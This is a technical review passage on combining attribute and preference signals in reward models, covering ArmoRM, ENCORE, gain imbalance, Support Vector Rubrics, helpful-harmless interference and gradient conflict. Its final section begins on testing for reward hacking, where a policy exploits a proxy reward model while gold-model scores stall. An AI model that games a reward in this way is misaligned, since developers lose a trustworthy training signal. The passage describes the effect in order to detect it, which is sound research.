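Each attribute's corrected score is its original score minus λ times the answer's verbosity score. λ is chosen separately for each attribute so that the corrected score has a rank correlation of zero with verbosity on the answers in UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.5 for both correctness and helpfulness, and answers A and B have verbosity scores of 1 and 4. A's correctness and helpfulness scores fall from 4 and 3 to 3.5 and 2.5, and B's fall from 3 and 4 to 1 and 2. A originally scored higher only on correctness, but after the correction it scores higher on both attributes.

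The correction has reversed the helpfulness ranking, which is a mistake if B was more helpful because it covered more. The zero correlation is also an average over one dataset, so it may not hold among the answers to a single prompt or among those a policy generates after many training steps. Changing the weights from prompt to prompt can also bring back some of the correlation.

The gating network sets those weights. It takes the backbone's feature vector at the last token of the prompt, passes it through three hidden layers, and applies a softmax, which turns the outputs into positive weights g that sum to 1. The reward is

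R = Σ gₖ(prompt) × r′ₖ

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained only the gating network and one scaling number, β, on about a million comparisons from ten datasets, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × (R(preferred) − R(rejected)))

β is necessary because the weights sum to 1 and the ratings run from 0 to 1, so R differs little between answers. A lead of 0.02 would give a predicted probability of 50.5%, however clear the preference. With β at its starting value of 100, the same lead gives 88%.

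The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so a policy can't change the weights by adding particular phrases to its answer. Users can also inspect the weights and attribute scores, because the code on the model's Hugging Face download page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, returns both along with the final score. These scores and weights explain the reward only if each head measures what its name suggests, which *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* disputes for some data.

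However, the rewards are less comparable across prompts than the attribute scores, because the gating network's loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. If the network puts most weight on a strictly rated attribute for one prompt and on a leniently rated one for another, equally good answers get different rewards. A developer who needs a fixed cut-off should apply it to the attribute scores.

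The table compares ArmoRM on RewardBench with the comparison model that supplied its backbone:

| Category | Comparison model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Since both models have the same backbone, the features already contained information about difficult answers that the original output layer did not use. The comparison doesn't show which change caused the gain, because ArmoRM adds the ratings, the verbosity correction, the gating network and new comparisons all at once, and the June 2024 paper has no run that removes only one of them. The new comparisons include 80,000 pairs of graded maths solutions, which may account for part of the gain in reasoning.

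SMORM scored about 9 points higher with a gating network than with a plain mean of its attribute scores, though the plain mean was a weak baseline. ArmoRM is no longer among the best models of its size. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a model of the same size, which scored 90.4 on hard chat.

### ENCORE and the entropy of ratings

ENCORE sets the weights without fitting them to anything. Li and colleagues started from 100 safety rules, such as respecting privacy and not stereotyping, and picked ten with GPT-4's help. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated both answers in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. For every rule, they computed the entropy of its ratings,

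H = −Σ p(rating) × log p(rating)

which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule k is then

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the rules and τ is 2 by default. A very large τ makes the weights equal, and a very small one gives almost all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy. Suppose 90% of answers get a 5 for privacy and the rest get a 1, while the ratings for tone are spread evenly from 1 to 5. The entropies are 0.33 and 1.61, so privacy gets a weight of 0.66 and tone 0.34.

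Entropy is penalised because Li and colleagues found that rules with higher-entropy ratings were less accurate, meaning that their ratings less often favoured the answer that people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset of safety comparisons and −0.96 on another. Their explanation is that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses. Another plausible explanation is that most answers comply with most safety rules, so a rule with low entropy flags a few clear violations, while a vague rule produces ratings across the whole scale.

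Neither explanation has to hold for other attributes. Suppose the better answer gets a 2 and the worse one a 1 in half of all pairs, and they get a 4 and a 3 in the other half. The four ratings are then equally common, so entropy is at its maximum for a four-point scale, yet the attribute ranks every pair correctly. Conversely, an attribute that gives every answer a 5 has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, though it can't rank any answers. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), the longer version of the paper, mentions constant ratings in an appendix.

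Li and colleagues also offer a theorem, which says that fitting the weights to comparisons would leave a high-entropy rule with a weight near zero. If all weights start at zero, the gradient for rule k is

−½ × (average rating of preferred answers − average rating of rejected answers)

The theorem correctly shows that if a rule rates preferred and rejected answers equally on average, the gradient for its weight is initially zero, so the weight doesn't move at first. But it defines "maximally entropic" as not rating correct answers higher than incorrect ones, so the result is about uninformative rules rather than entropy. The link between high entropy and uninformativeness has been observed in ten rules but not proved.

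The weight can also change later, once the other weights are no longer zero. Suppose preferred and rejected answers are equally long on average, but the helpfulness head overrates long answers. Verbosity alone then doesn't predict which answer is preferred, but giving it a negative weight cancels the error in helpfulness and makes the reward more accurate. Fitting the weights would produce this negative weight, but ENCORE can't because its weights are always positive.

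Li and colleagues tested ENCORE on the safety tasks in RewardBench with two starting models. Every row in the table uses attribute heads for the same ten rules, and only the weights differ.

| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network, as in ArmoRM | 86.0 | – |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

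ENCORE was best in both cases, and it also beat single-score models trained from the same starting weights on comparisons, which scored 82.7 and 79.3. But its lead is fragile. With Llama 3.1, most of its gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9. With Llama 3, random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points on average over three draws, more than ENCORE's lead over random weights, so differences of this size can apparently arise from almost arbitrary weights.

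The gating network added only 0.5 points over equal weights here, far less than in SMORM. This is probably because all ten rules and all the test prompts concern safety, so the best weights vary little between prompts. A gating network is more likely to be worthwhile for a reward model that covers chat, code and safety together.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

In the opening example, verbosity had three times the influence of the other attributes because its scores varied more. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) studies this effect for yes/no criteria. A verifier, a language model that checks one criterion at a time, scores an answer by the log probability it assigns to "yes" minus the log probability it assigns to "no". The gain of a criterion is the average score of the answers that meet it minus the average score of those that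 don't. When the verifier is more confident about one criterion than another, their gains differ, and so does their influence, because a criterion's effective weight is its nominal weight times its gain.

In the following example, answer P meets two criteria and answer Q meets one. For simplicity, an unmet criterion scores 0.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
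| Answer P | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Answer Q | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4.00 |

Q wins, although the verifier judged every criterion correctly. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two rewards into three parts:

reward(P) − reward(Q) = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal is the lead P would have if every criterion had the average gain of 7.33. P meets one more of the three criteria than Q, so the base signal is 7.33/3, or 2.44. The gain imbalance is −3.11, because the criterion that only Q meets has an above-average gain. The residual, which covers the verifier's deviations from its typical scores, is zero here. The three terms sum to −0.67.

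Unequal gains are common. With Mistral 7B as the verifier on PointRubric, which has six criteria per prompt, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the average therefore had about 2.5 times the influence of one with a gain one standard deviation below. The reward ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

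Fan and colleagues found that correcting for differences in gain made the ranking worse. When they used the true labels to help rescale every criterion to a gain of 1, the share of prompts with every pair of answers in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. On a second dataset, with a stronger verifier, Qwen3.6-27B, the share fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Rescaling magnifies noise in the criteria that are hard for the verifier. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, dividing by a gain of 20 reduces it to 0.25, but dividing by a gain of 5 reduces it only to 1.

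The same reasoning should apply to regression heads, although Fan and colleagues didn't test them. A head that predicts its attribute poorly gives scores close to the average, so it has little influence under equal weights. Standardising all the heads to the same spread, a common step before averaging, would give the least accurate head as much influence as the most accurate.

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one score can contribute. For each prompt, they pool the scores for all answers and criteria and split them into a low and a high cluster so that the scores lie as close as possible to their own cluster's median. They then move any score below the low median or above the high one to the nearer median. In the example, the medians are 0 and 5, so the 12 becomes a 5 and P wins by 3.33 to 1.67.

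This clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked prompts from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral on PointRubric, and from 37.0% to 42.1% with Qwen on the second dataset. A better verifier helped more than clipping on both datasets. On PointRubric, replacing Mistral with Qwen raised the share to 84.9% without clipping. The correct ranking in these tests is based on how many criteria each answer meets, so the tests don't show whether people would agree with it.

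Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B as a policy three times each on clipped and unclipped rewards. Its average score on WritingBench, a separate writing test which another model marks, was 52.2 with clipping and 45.8 without, up from 43.3 before training. The gap between the two is far larger than the variation between runs, so this is the best evidence here that how scores are combined can affect a policy.

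Another experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that nominal weights may mean little. They defined the correct ranking using PointRubric's own weights, which favour hard requirements. Applying those same weights to the verifier's scores, instead of equal weights, still improved the ranking in only four of ten settings, worsened it in four and changed nothing in two. A small network that learned the weights from labelled examples beat equal weights in nine of the ten, because its training could account for the verifier's scoring patterns.

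### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun and colleagues took weight fitting further and learned the criteria from comparisons too. For each pair in HelpSteer3, a language model proposed criteria that the preferred answer met better than the rejected one. The result, after merging duplicates and three rounds of refinement, was a bank of 1,024 criteria. For a new pair, a judge compares the two answers on each selected criterion and gives a result z between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if the first answer is better. The total is

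F = Σ αₖ(prompt) × wₖ × zₖ

Here w is a criterion's overall importance, which can't be negative, and α is its relevance to the prompt. A small network predicts α from the words in the prompt and sets it to exactly zero for most criteria.

The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. A standard version uses the loss max(0, 1 − F), which is zero once a pair's margin F reaches 1. Sun and colleagues instead use log(1 + exp(−F)), the Bradley-Terry loss with F as the score difference, which keeps falling as F grows but never reaches zero. They call the link to support vector machines an analogy. It fits their refinement step best, because each round involves finding pairs with a margin of 0.2 or less, writing convincing wrong answers to the same prompts, and proposing new criteria to separate them.

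On RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs in which superficial features often favour the wrong answer, this method chose correctly 82.8% of the time. The same judge scored 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself and 83.1% with criteria written by people. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights cut accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%, the largest drop of any ablation.

That drop seems to be mostly a matter of selecting the right criterion. Using only the top criterion for each prompt still gave 81.5%, so the other five added little, and equal weights let them outweigh it. The advantage also shrinks on less adversarial tests. Averaged over the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the method scored 87.2, compared with 87.0 for the same judge without any criteria and 90.3 for Skywork-Reward-V2. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores.

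### Biases that return through the weights

Absolute labels can keep annotators' biases, such as a preference for longer answers, out of a reward model, because a correctness rating needn't rise when an answer gets longer. Fitting the attribute weights to pairwise comparisons can bring those biases back. Suppose annotators prefer answer B in the opening example because it is longer. B scores 1 point lower than A on correctness, 1 point higher on helpfulness and 3 points higher on verbosity. If the three weights start at zero, one training step with a step size of 0.1 moves them to −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so the reward now rises with verbosity and falls with correctness.

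Removing verbosity from the list of attributes doesn't solve this if the helpfulness head also favours long answers, because the fit can still reward length by raising the weight on helpfulness. ArmoRM's correction prevents this for verbosity, but it can subtract only biases that have their own scores. ENCORE's weights don't come from comparisons, though the model that produced its ratings may have the same biases as the annotators.

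Sun and colleagues found that 118 of the 159 code criteria in their own bank concern formatting. They attribute this to the comparisons in HelpSteer3, where the preferred code often differed from the rejected code in presentation rather than in whether it worked. As a result, well-formatted code that fails can outscore working code with plainer formatting. This bias is easy to see because the criteria are written in plain English, but reweighting them cannot remove it if the bank has too few criteria about whether the code works.

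A developer can check whether annotators favor longer responses by fitting the weights twice, once on all comparisons and once on pairs of similar length. If the weight on helpfulness is much smaller in the second fit, the helpfulness score was probably acting as a proxy for length in the first. The second set of weights is then safer to use, even if it predicts the annotators' choices slightly less well.

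## Finding and handling conflicts between labels

A model trained on both kinds of label may do worse on one kind than a model trained on that kind alone. The cause can be the labels, the qualities they measure, or the network that has to learn both. Each cause has its own test, and a fix for one may not help with another.

| Conflict | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory labels | The ratings say A is more helpful than B, and the comparison says B is more helpful than A | Check both labels on the same pairs |
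| Trade-off | The most helpful answer about picking a lock is also the riskiest | Score many answers to each prompt and look for one that does well on both attributes |
| Interference | Learning about safety makes the network worse at judging helpfulness, although the labels are compatible | Compare the joint model with single-objective models on held-out labels |

Contradictory labels limit how low any network's loss can go. If half the labels on a pair favour A and half favour B, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives both answers the same score, and the loss on that pair stays at 0.69. Checking two labels for a contradiction only makes sense when both measure the same quality, since people can reasonably prefer a clear answer with a small error to a muddled one with no errors. As in the pilot for choosing labels, contradictions matter only if they occur more often than annotators reverse their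 own comparisons.

A high average correlation between two objectives can hide trade-offs on individual samples. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, found a correlation of 0.715 between helpfulness and honesty in their evaluation set, yet the two disagreed on 24.2% of samples. When asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, the version of their model trained for helpfulness speculated about Ronaldo's future, while the version trained for honesty kept to the source passage. On a request for a script to find credit card numbers in files, the two versions had complementary strengths, and a blend of them gave a better answer than either.

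It is therefore better to look for trade-offs prompt by prompt. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. The most helpful scores 3.8 for helpfulness, and the safest scores 4 for safety. If another answer scores 3.6 on both, the prompt has no serious trade-off. *GD²PO* (2026) uses a related measure during policy training, the share of sampled answers that score above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. This conflict lasted longer for helpfulness and safety than for tool calling. In the tool-calling task, adding a third reward raised the share early in training, but chance alone would do that, because two unrelated rewards disagree about half the time and at least two of three disagree about three-quarters of the time.

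A reward model can represent a trade-off without losing accuracy. Separate heads can score A as more helpful and B as safer, and the developer only has to choose between them when combining the scores. Interference between objectives does reduce accuracy. To test for it, developers can train a single-objective baseline with the same backbone and the same labels for that objective, then compare the two models on held-out labels. If the baseline is more accurate and the labels don't contradict each other, the shared network is having difficulty learning both objectives, and a larger backbone should narrow the gap.

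### 54 helpful and harmless reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on the helpful comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset, the harmless comparisons, or both. They used six base models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters) and three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. Each reward model had one head and learned only from comparisons, so the study doesn't cover absolute labels or attribute heads.

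They tested the models on 17 sets of helpfulness and reasoning tasks and eight sets of safety tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. To measure what joint training loses, they defined retention:

retention = items that the mixed model and at least one specialist get right / items that at least one specialist gets right

Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the safety tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova read this as limited transfer from the specialists to the mixed model.

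However, chance explains much of the shortfall. Suppose two specialists each get a random half of 100 items right. Together they cover about 75. A third model that also gets a random half right will get about 37 or 38 of those 75 right, so its retention is 0.5, even though training on one objective hasn't damaged another. If the mixed model's correct answers are unrelated to the specialists', its expected retention equals its accuracy. The mixed models' accuracy averaged 50.5% on the helpfulness tasks and 61.0% on the safety tasks, only slightly below their retention. A fairer baseline would be the share of the original pair's joint coverage that each specialist retains when retrained with a new seed. Tanwar and Atanasova already have the models to measure this.

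The specialists also make an odd standard of comparison. Some of the safety tasks contain only prompts that call for a refusal, and others only prompts that sound alarming but deserve an answer. The table shows accuracy on two matched sets of each, with XSTest taken from RewardBench:

| Test | Harmless only | Helpful only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
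| Average of the two | 52.2 | 51.4 | 75.0 |
| RM-Bench safety, should refuse | 97.4 | 8.3 | 84.0 |
| RM-Bench safety, should respond | 11.6 | 91.7 | 57.8 |
| Average of the two | 54.5 | 50.0 | 70.9 |

The harmless models almost always favour refusing, while the helpful models almost always favour answering. Only the mixed models can tell with any useful accuracy when to do which. They score lower than the harmless models on the safety tasks overall, about 61% against 71%, partly because five of the eight sets reward only refusal. Retention also understates their ability, because either the harmless or the helpful model gets nearly every item in these sets right, so a mixed model must get almost every item right to reach full retention.

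The harmless models' success on trick questions has a similar explanation. They scored 74% on an LLMBar set whose wrong answers look superficially good, while the helpful models scored 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But the harmless models scored only 16% on a set of ordinary instructions, where the better-looking answer usually is better. They seem to prefer the less helpful-looking answer in both sets, which happens to be correct on the trick questions.

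### Where the interference is real

Joint training made the mixed models worse at judging responses to dangerous requests. They scored the refusal higher only 42% of the time, against 96% for the harmless models. The drop depended heavily on model size, with the mixed SmolLM2 models preferring the refusal 15% of the time at 135 million parameters and 69% at 1.7 billion.

Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons gives better evidence, because the test data match the training data:

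| Base model | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

Joint training lowers the smallest SmolLM2 model's accuracy by about 6 points, the middle one's by about 4 and the largest one's by about 1, whatever the balance of helpful and harmless comparisons in the mixed test set. Interference should shrink with model size in this way because the labels are mostly compatible. A model that recognises harmful requests can favour refusals there and full answers elsewhere, and a larger network has more capacity to learn the distinction. GPT-2 doesn't follow the pattern, since its largest version loses at least as much as its smallest,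 though that version's mixed accuracy also varied most between seeds. These data don't show whether the gap vanishes at 8 or 70 billion parameters, but they give little reason to expect a 6-point loss there.

### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for a mechanism inside the models. A neuron is one unit in a network's feed-forward layers, and its activation is its output for a given input. For each specialist, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own training objective. The helpful and harmless specialists' sets overlapped by about half, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

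The random baseline is weak because both specialists started from the same pretrained model. A neuron that was highly active before training will probably stay active in both, regardless of what the two objectives share. Comparing each specialist's neurons with the most active neurons in the base model would show whether the overlap comes from the objectives or from the shared starting point.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the selected neurons do by setting their activations to zero, a procedure called ablation. Ablating the harmless models' selected neurons cut accuracy on safety tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, ablation cut accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on safety tasks by about 5. They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and suppresses the other.

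The detailed results fit a simpler explanation, that ablation pushes the model towards guessing. The harmless models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on XSTest prompts that call for refusal and rose from 6% to 33% on those that call for an answer. Almost every score on a two-answer test moved towards 50%, whether it started above or below. A specialist that is reliably wrong on the other objective will score higher on it if its answers become more random, even if none of its neurons suppressed anything.

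They then split the selected neurons into shared and unique sets and ablated each in the mixed models:

| Neurons removed | Safety tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Selected only in the harmless model | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Selected only in the helpful model | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter more. There are also more of them, since two equal sets with a 50% overlap share twice as many neurons as either has to itself, but that doesn't explain such a large difference on safety.

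The last experiment, activation patching, tests whether the two specialists' activations in the shared neurons have opposite effects on accuracy. The researchers copied activations from the helpful specialist into the mixed model and measured the change in accuracy, then did the same with the harmless specialist. A task scored +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. For shared neurons, the average was −0.50 on safety tasks, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with 0.09, which is too close to zero to show much.

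On safety tasks, the two specialists use the same neurons in opposing ways. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the objectives compete for those neurons. The neurons could also control whether the model refuses or answers, with the harmless specialist keeping them set to refuse and the helpful specialist keeping them set to answer. A good mixed model would then adjust them according to the prompt. To show competition, one would have to find that the mixed model sets them wrongly because it is trained on both objectives.

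### Why joint heads can still help

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose joint training method, SMORM, improved both the overall head and the attribute heads. Both results can hold because the setups differ. In the HH-RLHF experiments, a single output has to learn two rules that favour opposite kinds of answers. In SMORM, each kind of label has its own head, and the theory assumes that attributes and preferences are positively associated. SMORM also uses larger backbones, with at least 2 billion parameters, and its rating data adds more answers to train on. Even related labels don't always help, since NVIDIA got slightly worse results when predicting four more attributes.

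Shen and colleagues tested separate outputs under deliberate conflict, although they trained policies and not reward models. Their network has one backbone and a separate output layer for each objective, so the objectives' gradients mix only in the backbone, as in SMORM. They collected 7,500 pairs of answers for which helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers, trained on them with DPO, and scored the resulting policies with reward models:

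| Policy | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| One output layer, pooled labels | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| One output layer, weighted objectives | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Separate models, merged | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Separate layers, helpfulness output | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Separate layers, honesty output | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Pooling the labels gave very poor results. If contradictory preferences had only cancelled out, the policy would have stayed near its starting point, so something else must also have gone wrong. However, a single output layer worked nearly as well as separate layers when the training method tracked which objective each label belonged to. The lesson for a reward model is to avoid pooling labels that mean different things. Separate heads are a convenient way to do that, though they were only slightly more accurate than the alternatives here.

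### Gradient cosine and projection

A developer can look for interference during training by comparing the directions in which two losses push the shared parameters. Suppose the backbone had only two parameters. The comparison loss pushes them in the direction (1, 0), and the rating loss pushes in the direction (−0.5, 1). The cosine of the angle between the two is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

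cosine = (1 × −0.5 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1.118) = −0.45

A cosine of 1 means that the two losses' gradients point in the same direction, 0 means that a small step to reduce one loss leaves the other roughly unchanged, and a negative value means that such a step would increase the other. In a model with separate heads, the calculation should include only the backbone's gradients, because the heads share no parameters. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so the developer also needs, for comparison, the cosine between gradients from two batches with the same kind of label.

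One remedy is PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. As *AMPED* (2025) describes it, PCGrad checks pairs of gradients in random order, and if two have a negative dot product, it subtracts from one its projection onto the other. Here the projection of the rating gradient (−0.5, 1) onto the comparison gradient (1, 0) is (−0.5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1). The rating loss now changes only the second parameter, where the comparison gradient is zero. The full method also adjusts the comparison gradient, to (0.8, 0.4), and adds the two results.

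Ordinary joint training can still reduce both losses when the cosine is negative. Here, the plain sum of the two original directions is (0.5, 1), which makes progress on both. Joint training can harm one loss when the other's gradient is much larger. If the rating loss's gradient were four times as large, its direction would be (−2, 4), the sum would be (−1, 4), and each step would make the comparison loss worse. Rescaling the losses would fix that case as well as projection would, and it takes less compute.

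How often gradients conflict depends on the task. In *ORPG* (2026), which trains a policy for usefulness and harmlessness, the average cosine between the gradients was positive through most of training, and projection was needed only 6.5% of the time. Most of the improvement came while the gradients did not conflict. *ACE-SQL* (2026), which trains one backbone both to find the relevant database columns and to write the query, reports frequent conflicts throughout training and credits PCGrad with stabilising it. Training on comparisons and ratings of the same kind of answer seems closer to the *ORPG* case, but neither study trained a reward model.

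### Decline without a negative cosine

A positive cosine between two objectives' gradients is only weak evidence that the objectives don't conflict. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained policies on several rewards at once and found that one objective often declined while the others improved, even though the cosines between their gradients stayed mostly non-negative and drifted towards zero.

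In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for a correct answer, a clear layout and a short response. By the end of training, it answered 53.5% of test problems correctly when only accuracy was rewarded, and 35.9% when all three rewards were weighted equally. The two versions were close early in training, at 51% and 47%, but accuracy later fell 14 points from its peak with all three rewards and only 6 points with the accuracy reward alone.

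Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference, defined as a substantial fall in one objective from its peak while another improves. The definition covers both trade-offs and competition for parameters, and this case looks largely like a trade-off. The brevity reward goes to responses shorter than the running average of everything the model has written in training, so the target length keeps falling. The jointly trained model ended up writing responses of about 113 tokens, compared with about 505 for the accuracy-only model, which was probably too short to work through the problems. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though, since a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all three rewards with most of the methods they tried.

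Methods that adjust gradients didn't solve the problem either. MGDA, for example, looks for an update that improves every objective at once, but its accuracy on the smaller Qwen2.5 base model fell 42 points from its peak.

Lu and Jiang propose a different warning sign based on the policy's own answers. For a small enough step, an objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that answers with above-average combined scores also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose a policy writes a long, correct solution half the time and a short, wrong one the other half. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, the correct solution scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. The covariance of accuracy with the combined score is

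0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05

so training makes the correct solution less common.

This check caught one decline and missed others. In an instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness fell slightly. In the mathematics task, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell from 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang explain that the rule describes only a single step, but that can't be the full explanation, because steps that each raise accuracy can't lower it overall. Either the steps were too large for the approximation, or updates for one prompt worsened the answers to others, an effect the rule ignores. Gradient cosines also describe only a small step, so developers using either check should still plot every objective on held-out prompts, next to a run trained on that objective alone.

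### Reweighting, dropping and separating objectives

Reweighting is the easiest remedy for a trade-off, but it improves one objective by giving up some of another. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, tracks each objective's covariance and raises that objective's weight whenever a running average falls below a target. With the highest target they tried for accuracy, its share of the total weight rose from 33% to 74%. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The average never reached that target, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. A fixed weight or a simple schedule might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang didn't make that comparison on the mathematics task.

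COVER also failed where the decline was sudden. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank to about four tokens and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05, with or without COVER. At 7 billion parameters, only one of the four tested targets reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and also finished above equal weighting.

For a reward model with separate heads, the equivalent step is to change the weight on one loss and compare each head with its single-objective baseline. This can help if one loss dominates the backbone's gradients, but when labels contradict each other, a higher weight only determines which label the model fails to fit.

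Dropping an attribute is reasonable when the model learns it anyway. Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only run raised the clarity score from 0.03 to 0.89 without any reward for clarity, while the run with all three rewards reached 0.99. The extra 0.10 would not justify a large fall in accuracy, although they didn't test accuracy and clarity together without brevity. In a reward model, the developer can remove one attribute head at a time, retrain, and see whether the remaining heads improve. A head used only to explain scores can be trained on a frozen backbone, as in ArmoRM.

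Separate adapters go further by giving each objective its own features without a full copy of the network. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a frozen backbone processes its input. Zangooei and colleagues used one adapter per criterion in their judges, and DeepMind gave Sparrow's two reward models separate upper layers, but neither team measured how much this improved on sharing. Each adapter requires an extra pass through the adapted layers. The single-objective baselines show roughly how much separation could help. A gap of 6 points, as in the smallest SmolLM2 model, could justify the extra computation, but a gap of 1 point usually wouldn't.

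### Training ratings and comparisons to agree

A model's ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other even when the labels don't. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 rated two shorter versions of a sentence 6 and 8, then judged them a tie when comparing them side by side.

FairJudge, a judge that writes its verdicts as text, was trained to reduce such contradictions. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first on judgements with explicit rubrics, then on pairs of good and biased judgements. In the last stage, they rewarded comparisons and ratings that matched the same set of reference scores. A comparison earned 2 points if it agreed with the order of the two reference scores and 0 otherwise. A rating earned 2 points minus its distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0. The judge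 earned no points for consistency itself, so it could become consistent only by matching the reference scores in both formats.

The judge's ratings and comparisons agreed on 65.5% of the test items, up from 60.6% for the starting model. Several much larger models did worse, including DeepSeek-V3 at 52.9%. The last training stage also raised agreement with the reference verdicts by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three test sets, one of them labelled by people. Yang and colleagues don't report consistency without that stage, so it is unclear how much of the 5-point gain came from it. The consistency test also comes from the same pipeline as the training data.

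A reward model with scalar heads can't produce this exact contradiction, because each head's comparison of two responses follows from the scores it gives them. But the overall head can score A higher while the helpfulness head scores B higher. A developer could apply the same idea by adding comparisons derived from the ratings to the helpfulness head's training, so that the head learns both the scores and their order from the same ratings. Forcing the overall head to agree as well would be a mistake if annotators' comparisons reflect things the ratings leave out, because the penalty would erase that information.

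## Testing for reward hacking

A reward model trained on both comparisons and ratings can fit them without conflict and still be easy to exploit. Held-out labels cover answers much like those in the training data, but a policy trained for a high score soon writes answers unlike any that annotators saw. To test for reward hacking, a developer has to optimise a policy against the reward model and have a better evaluator judge the results.

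### The proxy-gold test

Most later tests follow the design of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The developer optimises a policy against the proxy by increasing amounts and scores the resulting answers with both the proxy and a gold model. Subtracting the starting policy's average score from each curve makes both start at zero. If the gold curve levels off or falls while the proxy curve keeps rising, the policy is hacking the reward.

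The horizontal axis is the distance from the starting policy, usually the KL divergence or its square root. For best-of-n sampling there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n selection and the original policy can be derived by ranking every answer the policy could write by proxy score. An answer's position in this ranking is u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An answer is the best of n when the other n − 1 all rank below it, so selection makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

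The formula gives about 0.64 (1.386 − 0.750) for n = 4 and about 5.0 (6.004 − 0.998) for n = 405.

| n | KL | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
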